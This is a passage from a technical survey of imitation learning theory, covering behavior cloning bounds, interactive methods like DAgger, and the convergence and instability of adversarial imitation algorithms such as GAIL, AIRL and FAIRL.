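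The third algorithm, DAeQuIL, extends DAgger to a chosen class of moments. Swamy and colleagues tested it on a simulated drone whose expert dodges trees sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. A learner that matches the average action flies straight into the tree, and so does DAgger, even with the expert's corrections. DAeQuIL got through the forest using moments that measure only whether the drone swerves, which suggests that the choice of moments can matter as much as the choice of game.

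### The price of the better bound

The reward game gives a bound of order $\epsilon T$ without querying the expert, but the policy player can face the same exponential search as the nested loop. In the example TREE, every action leads to a new branch and the expert always takes the rightmost one, so the policy player has to search among all $|A|^T$ paths. In the action-value games, the learner in effect chooses among the branches at only one node per level, so with two actions and 30 steps it has 60 options in total.

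Even a well-chosen reward does not remove the need to explore. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that if the reward is high along the expert's path and low everywhere else, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm still has to try the other paths to learn that they are bad. This is a worst case, since a discriminator that rewards each correct turn lets the learner find the expert's path one turn at a time, even if the learner can't rule out a better path elsewhere.

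Starting the learner in states from the expert's log, as Swamy and colleagues did in 2023, avoids the search among all paths. One of their algorithms works backwards from the last step:

1. Place the learner in a state that the expert visited at step $t$.
2. Take a random action, then follow the policies already learned for the later steps.
3. Use many such trials to solve a small imitation game over the choice at step $t$ alone.
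4. Move to step $t-1$ and repeat.

The total number of interactions needed grows at most like $T^4$, where $T$ is the length of the trip. Doubling $T$ multiplies this bound by 16, whereas it would square a number like $|A|^T$. A second algorithm trains a single policy for all steps, starting at random points in the expert's trips.

In both, the learner starts practice only from states the expert reached, so the cliff problem returns. The practical version, FILTER, therefore mixes expert states with ordinary starts. Its gap is at most the smaller of two bounds, one quadratic in $T$ for the error from expert states and one linear in $T$ for the error from ordinary starts. The proof does not show that training on the mixture makes either error small.

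With 25 demonstrations, cloning already matched the expert on the standard simulated robots, so Swamy and colleagues made those tasks harder by replacing some of the learner's actions with random ones. They also used two large mazes. FILTER beat both cloning and an improved version of GAIL on four of the five tasks. Starting every episode from an expert state worked best in the mazes, but for the walking robots it was best to start only half of the episodes that way.

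These results assume that the log gives the expert's state distribution exactly, that the policy class contains the expert, and that the learner can be placed in any chosen state. A simulator usually allows such placement, but a physical robot often does not. *The Virtues of Pessimism* suggests making the learner's value estimates pessimistic instead, so that the learner avoids states the expert never visited without exploring them.

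### Does cloning need the game at all?

The quadratic bound for cloning is an old argument for interactive methods, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenged it. They studied cloning with the *log loss*, which trains the policy to maximise the total log-probability of the expert's recorded actions. Practitioners already use this loss widely. If the expert is deterministic and belongs to a finite class $\Pi$ of policies, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the imitation gap after $n$ demonstrated trips is at most

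$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where total rewards lie between 0 and $R$. The length of the trip does not appear. With a million candidate policies and $\delta=0.05$, 1,400 trips bring the gap down to a tenth of $R$, whether a trip has 100 junctions or 1,000.

The proof counts bad trips instead of single mistakes. A trip is bad if the learner's choice differs from the expert's at least once. Until the first disagreement, both drivers pass through the same states, so the chance of a bad trip is the same whether the expert or the learner is driving. We can therefore estimate from the expert's log how often the learner will go wrong on its own trips. A bad trip loses at most $R$ in reward, however early the mistake comes.

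This is consistent with the $T^2$ results, which fix an average error per step and bound the damage it can do. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations, and if that limits the chance of *any* mistake on a trip, the error rate per step has to fall as trips get longer. On the cliff road, a policy that always goes over the edge has a small average error in the expert's states, but it gives every logged trip a probability of zero, so log loss would rule it out after one demonstration. The cliff example therefore shows a problem with measuring error by the average step, but does not prove that a log contains too little information.

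The gap between the learner and the expert is independent of the trip's length only if the total reward stays bounded as trips get longer and the same policy governs every step, as a single neural network does. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R=T$ and the gap grows linearly, and no method can do better in general, even one that asks the expert questions. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $T$, so the quadratic growth returns and asking the expert questions can help again.

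The guarantee can also be weaker when the expert randomises, because the gap can then shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If there are also rewards at every step, the number of trajectories needed can grow like $T^2$, and querying the expert doesn't change this worst case.

Foster and colleagues cloned experts for a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, giving the learner the same network architecture as the expert. The gap did not grow with task length in either case. It did grow in a third task, closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex expert and so $|\Pi|$ in effect grew with $T$.

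The interactive methods in this comparison, such as DAgger, query the expert. Foster and colleagues treat as a separate setting the case where the learner can interact with the environment but cannot query the expert, as in GAIL, and note that earlier work found better dependence on $T$ in that setting. Their result weakens the usual reason for preferring the reward game to cloning, but it does not show that the two are equivalent.

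### When practice or questions still help

Foster and colleagues describe cases where interaction helps for reasons unrelated to the number of steps in the task. One case has only two steps. The expert's first move follows a complicated random pattern, and its second is simple and can repair any first move. An offline learner that must choose a policy from the given class needs many demonstrations to copy the pattern, while DAgger can ignore the pattern and learn the second move.

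How the teacher's help is counted also matters. Foster and colleagues count whole trips, but a human teacher may charge for each answer. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) measures cost per labelled state and proves that a version of DAgger that asks about one state per round can beat cloning if mistakes are easy to recover from. This version also beat cloning in the paper's experiments on simulated robots, provided that an answer in a state the learner chose cost only modestly more than one from a recorded demonstration.

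Noise in the demonstrations can make the amount of data needed depend on the task's length again. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), the learner sees only a corrupted version of the expert's policy. Offline imitation still converges, but the data it needs can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For online imitation, the amount grows at most polynomially, and in some cases not at all.

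In the remaining cases, the learner cannot copy the expert. This can happen when the expert knows something the learner doesn't. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, give an example with five levers, one of which is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows which lever is correct, but the learner has to work it out from a hint after each pull, and some of the hints are wrong.

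In the log, the previous pull predicts the next one very well because the expert keeps pulling the correct lever. An offline learner picks its first lever at random, treats that pull as though the expert had made it, and repeats it. In one setting, it was still right only one time in five after 2,000 pulls. A learner trained on its own pulls doesn't treat them as the expert's and follows the hints instead. It matched the expert wherever the hints were at all informative.

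The offline learner did succeed in some settings, and in more settings when the expert was error-prone, since that expert's log shows what happens after a wrong pull. But a slight change in the noise could make it fail. Of these results, this one bears most directly on adversarial imitation, because the theory also covers methods that practise in the environment without querying the expert. The theory assumes that early mistakes can be repaired.

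The learner may also be too small a model. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance between the expert's and the learner's distributions over whole trips. Even when the best policy in the class is close to the expert, cloning with the log loss can end up at about $T$ times that policy's squared distance. A min-max estimator that compares whole trips avoids this factor in principle, but under a standard cryptographic assumption no efficient algorithm can do as well, even for a simple class of linear models. Any loss that adds up errors step by step, including the losses that online methods use, leads to a factor of order $T$.

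By this measure, interaction has no clear advantage. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* that the measure is too strict, since a learner can earn a high reward without resembling the expert. They trained language models on an arithmetic puzzle and on mathematics problems. When the expert was the same base model after reinforcement learning, cloning its answers matched its accuracy, and having the expert score the learner's own answers brought no further gain. When the answers came from a much stronger model or another source, cloning fell well short. In their theory, one cause arises within a single step. The expert may rarely give the kind of answer the learner can learn, so the log contains few examples of it, but an expert that scores the learner's own attempts can still recognise such an answer.

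Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, turned the on-policy Q game into an efficient algorithm, OVI, for learners of this kind. OVI requires only that the learner can represent the expert's action values, which can be much simpler than the expert's policy. For example, if a taxi driver alternates between two equally fast streets according to a private habit, a learner that copies the policy has to reproduce the habit, even though both streets have the same action value.

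OVI learns the policy for the first step, fixes it, then moves on to the second. The states at each step depend only on earlier choices, so the data for a step stay valid while the algorithm solves that step's game. Viano and colleagues also prove that, under the same assumption alone, any offline method needs an amount of data that grows with the number of states or the complexity of the expert's policy. In experiments with 50 random seeds, OVI outperformed cloning, DAgger and an offline method based on action values. Its lead was largest when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's.

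For the reward game, the most relevant analysis is *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025). It shows that without further assumptions, a learner that can't represent the expert may need exponentially many interactions, even if it can ask for the expert's action values. The paper's algorithm, GUITAR, starts the learner from recorded states, as FILTER does. The bound on its imitation gap includes a term $T\epsilon_\Pi$, where $\epsilon_\Pi$ measures how much improvement the learner's policy class rules out under the worst allowed reward. Rewards in this setting lie between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed $T$, and the bound is informative only if $\epsilon_\Pi$ is well below 1.

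They also found that the expert's states can be the wrong place to start practice. In one experiment, a barrier kept a four-legged robot from following the expert's path through a maze, so practice from states beyond the barrier was wasted. Starting from states recorded from a weaker policy that the robot could follow worked better.

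## Do small alternating steps reach the equilibrium?

The bounds for the reward game apply once training has stopped near an equilibrium, but small alternating steps do not always lead there. In very simple games they circle the equilibrium forever. Convergence proofs for adversarial imitation therefore either add something that stops the circling or apply only to an average over the run.

### Two actions in motion

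In the example with one state and two actions, the payoff is $(0.8-x)\,w$, where $x$ is the learner's probability of action 1 and $w$ is the reward for action 1 minus the reward for action 2. The equilibrium is $x=0.8$, $w=0$. Let the policy move down the slope of the payoff while the reward moves up it, both continuously:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=w,\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=0.8-x.$$

Start at $x=0.7$ and $w=0$. The learner picks action 1 too rarely, so $w$ rises and $x$ follows. When $x$ reaches 0.8, the learner matches the expert, but by then $w$ is 0.1, so $x$ keeps rising and turns back only at 0.9. On the way back it passes 0.8 with $w=-0.1$ and overshoots again, to 0.7. The pair moves in a circle of radius 0.1 around the saddle point and never gets closer, because the squared distance doesn't change:

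$$\frac{d}{dt}\big[(x-0.8)^2+w^2\big]=2(x-0.8)\,w+2w\,(0.8-x)=0.$$

Real training takes discrete steps. If both players move at the same time, each by 0.1 times its slope, every step follows a tangent to the circle and ends slightly outside it. The squared distance from the equilibrium is multiplied by $1+0.1^2=1.01$ at each step, so the distance grows by about 0.5% a step and doubles in about 140 steps. If the reward moves first and the policy responds to the new reward, as in GAIL, the outward drift disappears but the cycling continues. The distance stays between 0.098 and 0.103 however long training runs. With smaller steps, the players still cycle, and each lap takes more steps.

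Adding an entropy term $-\lambda H(x)$ to the payoff makes alternating steps converge. With $\lambda=0.1$, the saddle moves to $x=0.8$, $w\approx0.139$, and the policy's slope becomes $w-\lambda\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$. The new term damps the motion because it lowers the slope more as $x$ rises. Near the saddle, each alternating step now shrinks the distance to it by about 3%, and after 200 steps the pair is within 0.001 of the saddle. Simultaneous steps also converge if $\lambda$ is above about 0.016, but below that the damping is too weak to overcome their outward drift.

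A penalty on the reward, such as $-\tfrac{\mu}{2}w^2$, also damps the motion. With $\mu=0.3$ and no entropy, each alternating step shrinks the distance to the saddle by about 1.5%, and the saddle stays at $x=0.8$, $w=0$. Using the entropy and reward penalties together moves the saddle to $x\approx0.765$, so the learner no longer copies the expert exactly.

GAIL's own penalty also adds some damping. If the discriminator has a separate output for each action, its gradient near the equilibrium includes a term that pulls each logit back towards zero, with a strength of half the expert's frequency for that action. In this example, the pull is four times as strong for action 1 as for action 2.

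### Why the averages are right

Over a full lap of the circle, $x$ averages 0.8 and $w$ averages 0, which is the equilibrium. The same happens with alternating steps. Each reward update changes $w$ by $0.1\times(0.8-x)$, so the sum of the errors $0.8-x$ equals the total change in $w$ divided by 0.1. Since $w$ stays within about 0.1 of zero, the average of $x$ over $T$ steps is within about $1/T$ of 0.8. After 1,000 steps the average is off by at most about 0.001, while the policy at a randomly chosen step is off by about 0.06.

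This is a case of a general theorem. Let $U(\pi,r)$ be the payoff, which the policy player minimises and the reward player maximises. Assume that it is convex in the policy player's strategy and concave in the reward. Over $T$ rounds the players choose $\pi_t$ and $r_t$, with averages $\bar\pi$ and $\bar r$. If both use no-regret updates, then

$$\frac1T\sum_t U(\pi_t,r_t)\le\min_\pi\frac1T\sum_t U(\pi,r_t)+\epsilon_\pi,$$

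$$\frac1T\sum_t U(\pi_t,r_t)\ge\max_r\frac1T\sum_t U(\pi_t,r)-\epsilon_r,$$

where $\epsilon_\pi$ and $\epsilon_r$ shrink towards zero as $T$ grows. Combining the two inequalities removes the payoffs that actually occurred:

$$\max_r\frac1T\sum_t U(\pi_t,r)-\min_\pi\frac1T\sum_t U(\pi,r_t)\le\epsilon_\pi+\epsilon_r.$$

Convexity means that the payoff at the average policy is at most the average payoff, and concavity gives the reverse for the average reward. Therefore

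$$\max_r U(\bar\pi,r)-\min_\pi U(\pi,\bar r)\le\epsilon_\pi+\epsilon_r.$$

The left side is the *duality gap*, the total that the two players could gain if each changed its strategy alone. It is zero only at an equilibrium. In imitation, copying the expert makes the payoff zero against any reward, so the subtracted term on the left is at most zero. The average policy's worst-case shortfall is therefore at most $\epsilon_\pi+\epsilon_r$, and this shortfall bounds the imitation gap.

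Gradient steps typically achieve a regret per round of order $1/\sqrt T$, so halving the gap takes four times as many rounds. This holds even for the simultaneous updates that spiral outwards, provided that the strategies stay within fixed limits and the step size is proportional to $1/\sqrt T$. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) applies the same kind of argument to a game between a learned simulator and a policy chosen to expose its errors. It shows that if the simulator's regret per round goes to zero, so does its average error in predicting returns.

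### The trouble with an average policy

The average policy in the theorem is a mixed policy like the one Syed and Schapire's algorithm returns, which picks one of the $T$ policies at random before each trip. Using it after a GAIL run of 500 rounds requires storing 500 networks. If the first 50 always crash the taxi, the mixed policy crashes on a tenth of its trips. That crash rate would be unacceptable in practice, but it is consistent with the theorem because the effect of a fixed number of bad early policies shrinks as $T$ grows.

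Swamy and colleagues note that a mixture can be turned into one ordinary policy. This requires averaging the occupancy measures and reading off the action probabilities in each state. Averaging the action probabilities directly gives the wrong answer. Suppose one policy reaches a junction on 90% of its trips and always turns left there, while another reaches it on 10% of its trips and always turns right. In an equal mixture of the two, 90% of the turns are to the left, but averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that turns left half the time. The correct calculation needs every policy's visit frequency in every state, which nobody can tabulate for a large environment. Averaging the networks' weights is no substitute, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights.

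People usually keep only the last policy, which the averaging theorem does not cover. Rewards are easier to average, because one can average their outputs. But in the example without entropy, averaging them only leads to the flat equilibrium reward.

### Where convexity fails

The theorem also requires the payoff to be convex in the policy player's strategy. It is convex in mixtures and occupancy measures, but not in action probabilities. Suppose a taxi must turn left at two junctions to reach its destination, and the reward is 1 for arriving. If the policy turns left with probabilities $x_1$ and $x_2$, its expected return is $x_1x_2$. Always turning right gives a return of 0 and always turning left gives 1, an average of 0.5. The policy halfway between them turns left half the time at each junction, and its expected return is only 0.25.

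Gradient steps can also get stuck at the policy that always turns right. Changing either turn alone doesn't change the score, so the slope is zero in both directions and the point is *stationary* for the policy, even though no policy scores lower. With neural networks, the action probabilities and the reward are both complicated functions of the weights, so the payoff is generally no longer concave on the reward side either.

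A convergence theorem for GAIL therefore has to deal with the lack of convexity. It also matters whether the theorem applies to the individual policies or only to their average over a run, because the average can converge while the individual policies keep circling the equilibrium.

### Giving the reward a head start

The circling stops if the reward is set to its best value for the current policy before each policy step. In the two-action example with the penalty $\mu=0.3$, that value is $w=(0.8-x)/0.3$. With a step size of 0.1, each policy step then closes a third of the remaining distance to $x=0.8$, taking $x$ from 0.7 to 0.733 and then 0.756, without overshooting.

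Guan, Xu and Liang (2020) analyse this arrangement in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*. In each round, the algorithm starts the reward from a random point, improves it with $K$ gradient steps, and then takes one policy step. The main assumption is that the payoff is strongly concave in the reward's parameters, so it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount. A penalty can ensure this, and the reward need not be linear. The only condition on the dynamics is that the learner's visits to states settle into a stable pattern, though most of the results also require finitely many states and a policy stored as a table.

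With several kinds of policy update, including TRPO, the error falls like $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. With TRPO and an entropy term, it falls roughly like $1/T$. The number of samples needed to reach an error of $\epsilon$ then grows roughly like $1/\epsilon^2$, compared with $1/\epsilon^3$ for TRPO without entropy and $1/\epsilon^4$ for the other updates. For $\epsilon=0.01$, these rates give ten thousand, a million and a hundred million, before multiplying by constants that can be huge. Several of the bounds contain a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is a million when $\gamma=0.99$, so the bounds are a poor guide to actual training times.

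Guan and colleagues bound the average of each policy's *own* worst-case payoff, so a single policy drawn at random from the run is good in expectation and no mixture is needed. This bound is stronger than the averaging theorem, which allows one policy's error to cancel another's, as the errors at $x=0.7$ and $x=0.9$ do on the circle.

The analysed algorithm needs a new inner loop, which fits a reward instead of solving a reinforcement learning problem. This takes much less computation than the inner loop in classical inverse reinforcement learning, and $K$ only has to grow with $\log(1/\epsilon)$. But each reward step uses fresh data from the current policy, and GAIL takes only one such step per round.

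### Two timescales

An algorithm can keep the reward close to a best response without an inner loop by giving the reward larger steps than the policy, which is called a *two-timescale* update. But different step sizes alone do not stop the cycling. In the two-action example without penalties, a faster reward only stretches the circle into an ellipse. With the penalty $\mu=0.3$ and small steps, $x$ approaches 0.8 without overshooting once the policy's step size is less than about 1/44 of the reward's.

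*On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves convergence for alternating updates, with the policy and the reward each updated once per round. The reward is a weighted sum of fixed features with a quadratic penalty on the weights, while the policy can be a neural network. The ratio of the policy's step size to the reward's must be at most $\mu/(30L+5)$, where $L$ measures how quickly the policy's slope can change. With $\mu=0.3$, the ratio cannot exceed 0.06.

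The theorem guarantees only that the run comes close to a stationary point at some round. Reaching a squared gradient of size $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon$ rounds, each with about $1/\epsilon$ samples. The taxi that always turns right shows that a stationary point need not be an equilibrium, so the learner could come close to one and still imitate badly.

Chen and colleagues also trained GAIL on two small control tasks and on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with five runs per setting. For the fixed-feature reward, they froze the first two layers of a randomly initialised network and trained only the last. Taking ten reward steps per round instead of one simplifies the proofs but made little difference in these tests. Training every layer of the reward, which drops the linear structure that the proofs assume, gave slightly better imitation, but the training tended to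 be unstable and took longer to converge.

### One small step each

Stronger conclusions are possible when the environment has a special structure. *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (Cai, Hong and colleagues, 2019) studies control problems such as keeping a car in its lane. The state is a list of deviations, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, and the policy multiplies the state by a matrix to choose the action. The reward is the negative of a weighted sum of squared deviations and squared actions, and the reward player adjusts the weights.

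Both players take one gradient step per round, and the *last* policy and reward converge to the unique saddle point. Eventually their distance from it shrinks by at least a fixed percentage each round, as with the damped steps in the two-action example. The payoff is not convex in the policy even here, so the proof tracks a *potential function*, a combination of the payoff and the sizes of the latest steps, which falls every round even though the payoff goes up and down.

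If the reward's steps are too large relative to the policy's, the controller may become unstable, so that small deviations from the lane grow without limit. If they are too small, the convergence proof fails. Both problems can be avoided only if the reward weights stay far enough above zero. The proof also assumes exact gradients and a strongly convex penalty on the weights. Cai and colleagues show that without a penalty, the saddle point recovers the expert exactly. A penalty can shift it, as it did from 0.8 to 0.765 in the example with two penalties.

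Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, prove that GAIL can reach a global optimum with two-layer networks for both the policy and the reward. The proof uses the performance difference lemma instead of convexity. With the action values held fixed, each term in the lemma's sum over the expert's states is linear in the learner's action probabilities. This linearity is enough because the proof compares the learner only with the expert, not with every possible policy.

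In an idealised version with exact action values, the policy takes the same mirror-descent step as in Shani and colleagues' algorithm, with step size $\eta$. In each state this step satisfies

$$\eta\sum_a\big(\pi_E(a|s)-\pi_k(a|s)\big)Q_k(s,a)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\|\pi_k)-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\|\pi_{k+1})+c\,\eta^2,$$

where $c$ is a constant. A round in which the learner falls well short of the expert under the current reward must therefore also bring its policy closer to the expert's. Adding up $T$ rounds cancels all the intermediate KL terms. What remains is at most the initial distance, $\log|A|$ for a learner that starts by choosing at random, plus $c\,\eta^2T$. Dividing by $\eta T$ and setting $\eta=1/\sqrt T$ gives an average shortfall of order $1/\sqrt T$. A similar sum bounds the reward player's regret.

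Neural networks add approximation errors to this argument, which Zhang and colleagues control by making the networks extremely wide. A very wide network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights near their starting values. The width has to grow like $T^6$ to achieve the $1/\sqrt T$ rate, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds and a network 4,096 times as wide. The policy and reward each take one small step per round, but the method still needs an inner loop, now to evaluate the policy. A third network has to learn the action values before every policy step, and the number of updates it needs grows at least in proportion to the width.

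The proof also assumes that, throughout training, the learner visits the expert's states often enough to keep the density ratio from growing too large. A learner that has not yet found the expert's route violates this assumption. The guarantee applies to the mixed policy. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) continues this line of work by analysing global optimality for inverse reinforcement learning with networks that have far more parameters than they need.

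In *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) remove the assumption about visits by making the learner explore. Their algorithm estimates a model of the dynamics from all earlier episodes and adds a bonus to the value of actions whose results are still uncertain. Each round has one policy step, one episode and one reward step. Evaluating the policy takes a backward pass through the model, which requires computation but no further episodes.

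The dynamics and the rewards must be linear in known features. With $d$ features, trips of $H$ steps, $K$ rounds and $N$ demonstrated trips, the learner's average worst-case shortfall is, up to constants and logarithms, at most

$$\frac{H^2d^{3/2}}{\sqrt K}+\frac{H^{3/2}d}{\sqrt N}.$$

More practice shrinks only the first term. The second comes from estimating the expert's behaviour from a limited set of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. Liu and colleagues credit Shani and colleagues with the same dependence on $K$ and $N$ for finite environments. Liu and colleagues also give an offline version, which learns from an additional fixed dataset, subtracts the uncertainty bonus instead of adding it, and returns a mixed policy. *Provably Efficient Off-Policy Adversarial Imitation Learning with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) addresses learners that reuse data from earlier policies.

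| Result | Policy, per round | Reward, per round | Main restriction | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | One step | Inner loop | Strongly concave in the reward | A random policy from the run, in expectation |
| Chen and colleagues | One small step | One larger step | Reward linear in fixed features | The best round, to a stationary point |
| Cai and colleagues | One step | One step | Linear dynamics, quadratic reward | The last policy and reward |
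| Zhang and colleagues | One step after a long evaluation | One step | Extremely wide networks | The mixed policy |
| Liu and colleagues | One step | One step | Dynamics and reward linear in features | The average over the run |

### The last iterate in 2025 and 2026

None of these theorems covers the usual practice of training ordinary neural networks with small steps and keeping the final policy. Recent work on imitation has not closed this gap with simpler updates. The algorithm in *Provable Benefits of Regularization* brings back the inner loop as planning. In each round, it solves for the policy by working backwards from the end of the task, using a formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. It then runs that policy for only one episode and takes one mirror-descent step on the reward.

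Most direct results about last iterates come from related problems. *A Two-Timescale Primal-Dual Framework for Reinforcement Learning via Online Dual Variable Guidance* (2025) treats ordinary reinforcement learning with a known reward and an entropy term as a saddle-point problem. It updates a value function and a policy at different speeds, using data from a single continuing trajectory. The last iterates of both converge to the optimum with probability 1. Under a stronger condition on how thoroughly the trajectory covers the environment, the mean squared error of the variables that represent the policy falls roughly like $k^{-2/3}$ after $k$ steps. The result applies to environments small enough to represent the value function and policy as tables.

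Constrained reinforcement learning is closer to the imitation game, because the multipliers on its constraints act like the learned reward. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) studies the last iterate in that setting for dual and primal-dual methods. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) considers language models trained on human feedback under safety constraints. According to the paper, standard updates generally guarantee convergence only for the average iterate, and the last iterate can fail to converge even when the saddle point is unique and a KL penalty adds curvature to the policy's side of the problem. The entropy term that was enough for two actions therefore does not ensure convergence in general.

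The remedy in that paper is an *optimistic* update, in which each player anticipates the other's next move. In its simplest form, a player follows twice its current slope minus its previous one, which assumes the slope will keep changing as it just did. In the two-action example without a penalty, simultaneous steps of size 0.1 moved the pair about 0.5% further from the saddle each time. Optimistic steps of the same size bring it about 0.5% closer and leave the saddle where it was, so the learner still ends up copying the expert exactly. For the constrained problem, the paper proves last-iterate convergence when the policy can be any probability distribution. In that problem the constraints are given in advance, whereas an imitation learner must find its reward from a limited set of demonstrations.

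## Why is training unstable, and what helps?

Small alternating steps can circle the equilibrium even when both players use exact slopes. In a real run, both must estimate their slopes from samples, which adds new problems. The learner's estimates of long-term value lag behind the changing reward. The discriminator can become so accurate that its reward no longer indicates how the learner can improve. Algorithms that reuse old trips compare the expert with policies the learner no longer uses. The formula that turns $D$ into a reward also matters, because a poor choice can reward the learner for staying alive, or for crashing, regardless of what the expert did.

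### Values that lag behind the reward

The original GAIL estimated an action's value by adding up the rewards that followed it. Many later versions train a separate network, the *critic*, to predict these values. The critic learns by *bootstrapping*, which moves each estimate towards the latest reward plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state. This requires less interaction with the environment, but errors in one estimate spread to others.

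In ordinary reinforcement learning, the critic's target moves because the critic changes, and in adversarial imitation it also moves because the reward changes. Suppose an update to the discriminator lowers the reward by 0.1 everywhere. With $\gamma=0.99$, the true value of every action in an endless task falls by 10, and the critic needs many updates to catch up, during which the discriminator changes again.

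Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that the discriminator's errors add to the critic's at every step and accumulate over the rest of the episode. They tried two methods that use running statistics to keep returns on a steady scale. Neither helped, and both clearly worsened results on Hopper and Walker. They attribute this to the statistics still including rewards from outdated discriminators, which slows the critic down when it needs to adapt quickly.

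Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) found that starting from a cloned policy, as Ho and Ermon had suggested, gave very little overall gain on most tasks. Their study, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, trained more than 500,000 agents to compare over 50 design choices. The cloned policy usually deteriorated quickly because its first updates came from an untrained critic and an untrained discriminator.

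### A discriminator that wins too easily

If the learner's behaviour barely overlaps with the expert's, an accurate discriminator outputs nearly zero for everything the learner does, as an overfitted one would. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main weaknesses of adversarial imitation.

How much the policy can learn from the discriminator's output depends partly on the reward formula. Suppose $D$ is 0.001 for a bad turn and 0.002 for a slightly better one. GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is then about 0.001 and 0.002, and larger rewards elsewhere on the trip would swamp the difference. Using the logit as the reward gives −6.9 and −6.2, a difference of 0.7. But if the discriminator's output is exactly the same for both turns, any formula based on that output will give them the same reward.

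An overfitted discriminator can also produce narrow peaks of high reward around the logged pairs. Blondé and colleagues describe how bootstrapping copies a peak from the reward into the critic, and the policy then adapts to the critic's peak instead of to the expert's general behaviour. Versions of GAIL without bootstrapping should suffer less, because they add up observed rewards over a whole trip, which dilutes a single peak.

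Diwan and colleagues encountered instability when they trained a simulated figure to walk in a particular style with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a relative of GAIL that compares transitions between states. The figure learned to walk, but its performance fluctuated substantially throughout training and was visibly worse again at 16 million samples.

### Old trips in the buffer

Two off-policy versions of GAIL from 2018, SAM and Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), reduce the amount of interaction with the environment needed by up to a factor of 100, according to Blondé and colleagues. They do this partly by training repeatedly on past trajectories from a replay buffer, so their discriminators compare the expert with a mixture of past policies.

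In the two-action example, the expert picks action 1 with probability 0.8. Suppose the learner has already reached 0.9, but the buffer still averages 0.5. The ideal logits for that buffer are 0.47 for action 1 and −0.92 for action 2, so the reward is still higher for action 1, which the learner already overuses. The learner keeps overshooting until enough new trips enter the buffer. Both algorithms recompute stored rewards with the latest discriminator, but this does not solve the problem, because that discriminator was fitted to the old mixture.

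Even so, old data seems to help more than it hurts. Orsini and colleagues got the best results when the discriminator drew its examples of learner behaviour from the largest possible buffer. On most tasks, never deleting anything from the policy's buffer also worked better. This may be because varied examples make overfitting harder.

### Four ways to turn D into a reward

Researchers have used several formulas to turn the discriminator's output into a reward, including one from FAIRL, a 2020 method. Each is a function of the logit $\ell=\log D-\log(1-D)$, which for an ideal discriminator is the log of the density ratio.

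| Name | Reward in terms of $D$ | Reward in terms of $\ell$ | $D=0.2$ ($\ell=-1.39$) | $D=0.5$ ($\ell=0$) | $D=0.8$ ($\ell=1.39$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log(1+e^{\ell})$ | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.61 |
| AIRL | $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | $\ell$ | −1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| FAIRL | $-\frac{D}{1-D}\log\frac{D}{1-D}$ | $-\ell e^{\ell}$ | 0.35 | 0 | −5.55 |
| log D | $\log D$ | $-\log(1+e^{-\ell})$ | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.22 |

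GAIL's reward is always positive and changes most where the expert goes more often than the learner, while the log D reward is always negative and changes most where the learner goes more often. AIRL's reward is symmetric between the two cases.

With an ideal discriminator, the learner's average reward under AIRL's formula is

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi\log\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}}{\rho_\pi}=-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\|\rho_{\pi_E}),$$

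with both occupancy measures rescaled to add up to 1. This divergence becomes infinite if the learner does anything that the expert never does. The Jensen–Shannon divergence behind GAIL's formula is bounded, so a single unmatched state can only cost so much. Averaging FAIRL's reward gives $-\mathrm{KL}(\rho_{\pi_E}\|\rho_\pi)$, which becomes infinite if the learner never does something that the expert does.

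FAIRL's reward is highest at $\ell=-1$, where the learner goes 2.7 times as often as the expert, and falls steeply where the expert goes more often. According to Chirra and colleagues, FAIRL's inventors argued that the learner would gradually expand to cover the expert's behaviour from the outside in. The two-action example casts doubt on this for small steps. At $x=0.5$, FAIRL's reward is −0.75 for action 1 and 0.37 for action 2, so a small policy step makes action 1 rarer, although the expert picks it 80% of the time. The divergence formula is correct, but the reward inside it depends on the policy, and holding that reward fixed during a policy step changes the direction of the slope.

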